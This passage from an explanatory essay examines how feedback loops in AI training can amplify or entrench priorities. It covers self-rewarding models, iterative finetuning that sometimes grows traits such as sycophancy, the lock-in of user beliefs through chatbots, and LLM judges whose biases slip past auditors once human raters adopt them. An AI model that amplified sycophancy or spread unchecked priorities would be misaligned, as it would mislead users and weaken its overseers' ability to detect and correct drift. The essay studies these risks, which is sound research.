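A mathematical result seems to point the other way. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that, under their assumptions, the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially as a model trains on its own rewards. If early priorities washed out like this, there would be little to worry about. But the reward in their proof is the log-probability that the model gives its own answer. The ideal update for that reward is

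new π(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 + β),

where π(y) is the probability of answer y and β sets how strongly each round follows the reward. With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. A model that recommends independence 60% of the time and loyalty 40% would recommend independence 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three.

In this example, the model's indecision vanishes while its original lean grows. Fu and colleagues measure a poor start by the average of 1/π for the model's favourite answer, which here falls from 1.67 to 1.04. Most LLM judges give a verdict rather than a log-probability, so the example applies to them only to the extent that they favour text familiar to them.

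Experiments with whole models suggest that growth of this kind is uncommon. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait, such as sycophancy or cynicism about human nature, and trained each new generation on the previous one's output. When the models were trained only to imitate that output, the trait usually held steady or faded. In one set of 270 runs, only 12 showed amplification, defined as a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale by the fourth generation or later. Stronger traits often came with less coherent text.

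Preference training gave a different result. In each round, the model learned to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. Traits reliably grew in some settings when each round continued from the latest model, but mostly did not when each round restarted from the original. The design assumes that whoever supplies the preferences always likes the newer answers. Roe and colleagues acknowledge that real users may stop preferring a trait once it becomes extreme, and a judge could too.

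These results are reassuring about whether a trait will grow over generations, but less so about whether it will fade. With enough training examples, one trait lasted at least 20 generations without getting stronger. A judge's mild preference for caution could affect every model in such a line even if it never grew.

### When the users change too

The loops described so far contain only models, but *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one that includes people. Under this hypothesis, chatbots learn beliefs from users, repeat them to users and then learn them again, until false beliefs become entrenched. The paper formally defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief.

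In their mathematical model, N − 1 users and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes a new, noisy measurement at every step. The AI combines the users' estimates and announces the result, and the users treat it as independent evidence even though it already contains their own views. If λ₁ is the AI's trust in each user and λ₂ is each user's trust in the AI, the outcome depends on whether

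(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂ > 1.

Each time old evidence travels from the users to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by the product. At 0.9, an early measurement has almost no influence after 50 round trips. At 1.1, it counts about 117 times over, while new measurements arrive only at a steady rate and cannot outweigh it. When the product is above 1, the probability that the group settles on the true value is zero. With 100 users, trust levels slightly above 0.1 are enough to push the product above 1, although people may trust each source less as the group grows.

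The researchers also used GPT-4.1 Nano to simulate both 100 users and the trusted authority. On all four topics, taken from a Reddit debate forum, opinions converged near one end of the scale. Some convergence was to be expected, because the simulated users were told how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence.

Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that real users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public website over a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On those subjects, diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward at all three dates on which the site switched to a new model version, as the hypothesis predicts. In a separate analysis of the most active users, all six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of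 the falls were statistically significant. The researchers don't know why the drops occurred, and call the evidence preliminary. They also could not observe whether OpenAI had trained the new versions on the opinions of users like these.

None of this directly concerns LLM judges, but they can cause the same double counting. If a model is trained on a judge's verdicts and then agrees with the judge, that agreement partly reflects the judge's own opinion. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) makes the same point about related models, whose agreement with a judge is not independent verification.

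Keeping track of where opinions come from may help. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained models to give less weight to reports that merely repeat earlier ones. In simulated feedback loops, this reduced drift and two related measures of error by 65% to 77% for Qwen models and by 79% to 91% for Phi models. The simulated people followed a fixed formula for three rounds, so the size of the effect in real use is unknown.

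### Ordinary path dependence or costly drift

Most of the evidence fits ordinary path dependence. Developers have corrected and even overcorrected length bias in reward models. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a fixed judge nearly stopped the decline that followed moderate corruption. Restarting from the original model stopped most of the growth that Roe and colleagues saw. Developers can use both remedies against biases that no one has identified. However, these remedies only limit growth and do not remove a priority that the fixed judge or the original model already has.

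Drift in a model's priorities would be harder to reverse if developers kept training the same model and let it judge its own progress, and harder still if they discarded old versions. If every competent judge shared a priority, replacing one judge with another would not remove it. The most troubling case is one in which people's opinions shift along with the models. An auditor who compared a judge with human raters would then find no bias, because the raters would have adopted the judge's priority. Recovering the earlier standard would require a record of what people used to think and a reason to prefer that standard. People do change their minds for good reasons, so some of what an auditor called drift might be improvement.

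Researchers have barely examined how hard it is to reverse a model's preferences. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that settled preferences become harder to change once a model passes a certain point in its development. It proposes training a model until it reverses one of its refusals, then measuring how far the training had to move the model and how much its score on a general benchmark fell. If these changes grew sharply across successive versions, that would be a sign of approaching lock-in. If they stayed small, developers could still change the preference once they had found it.
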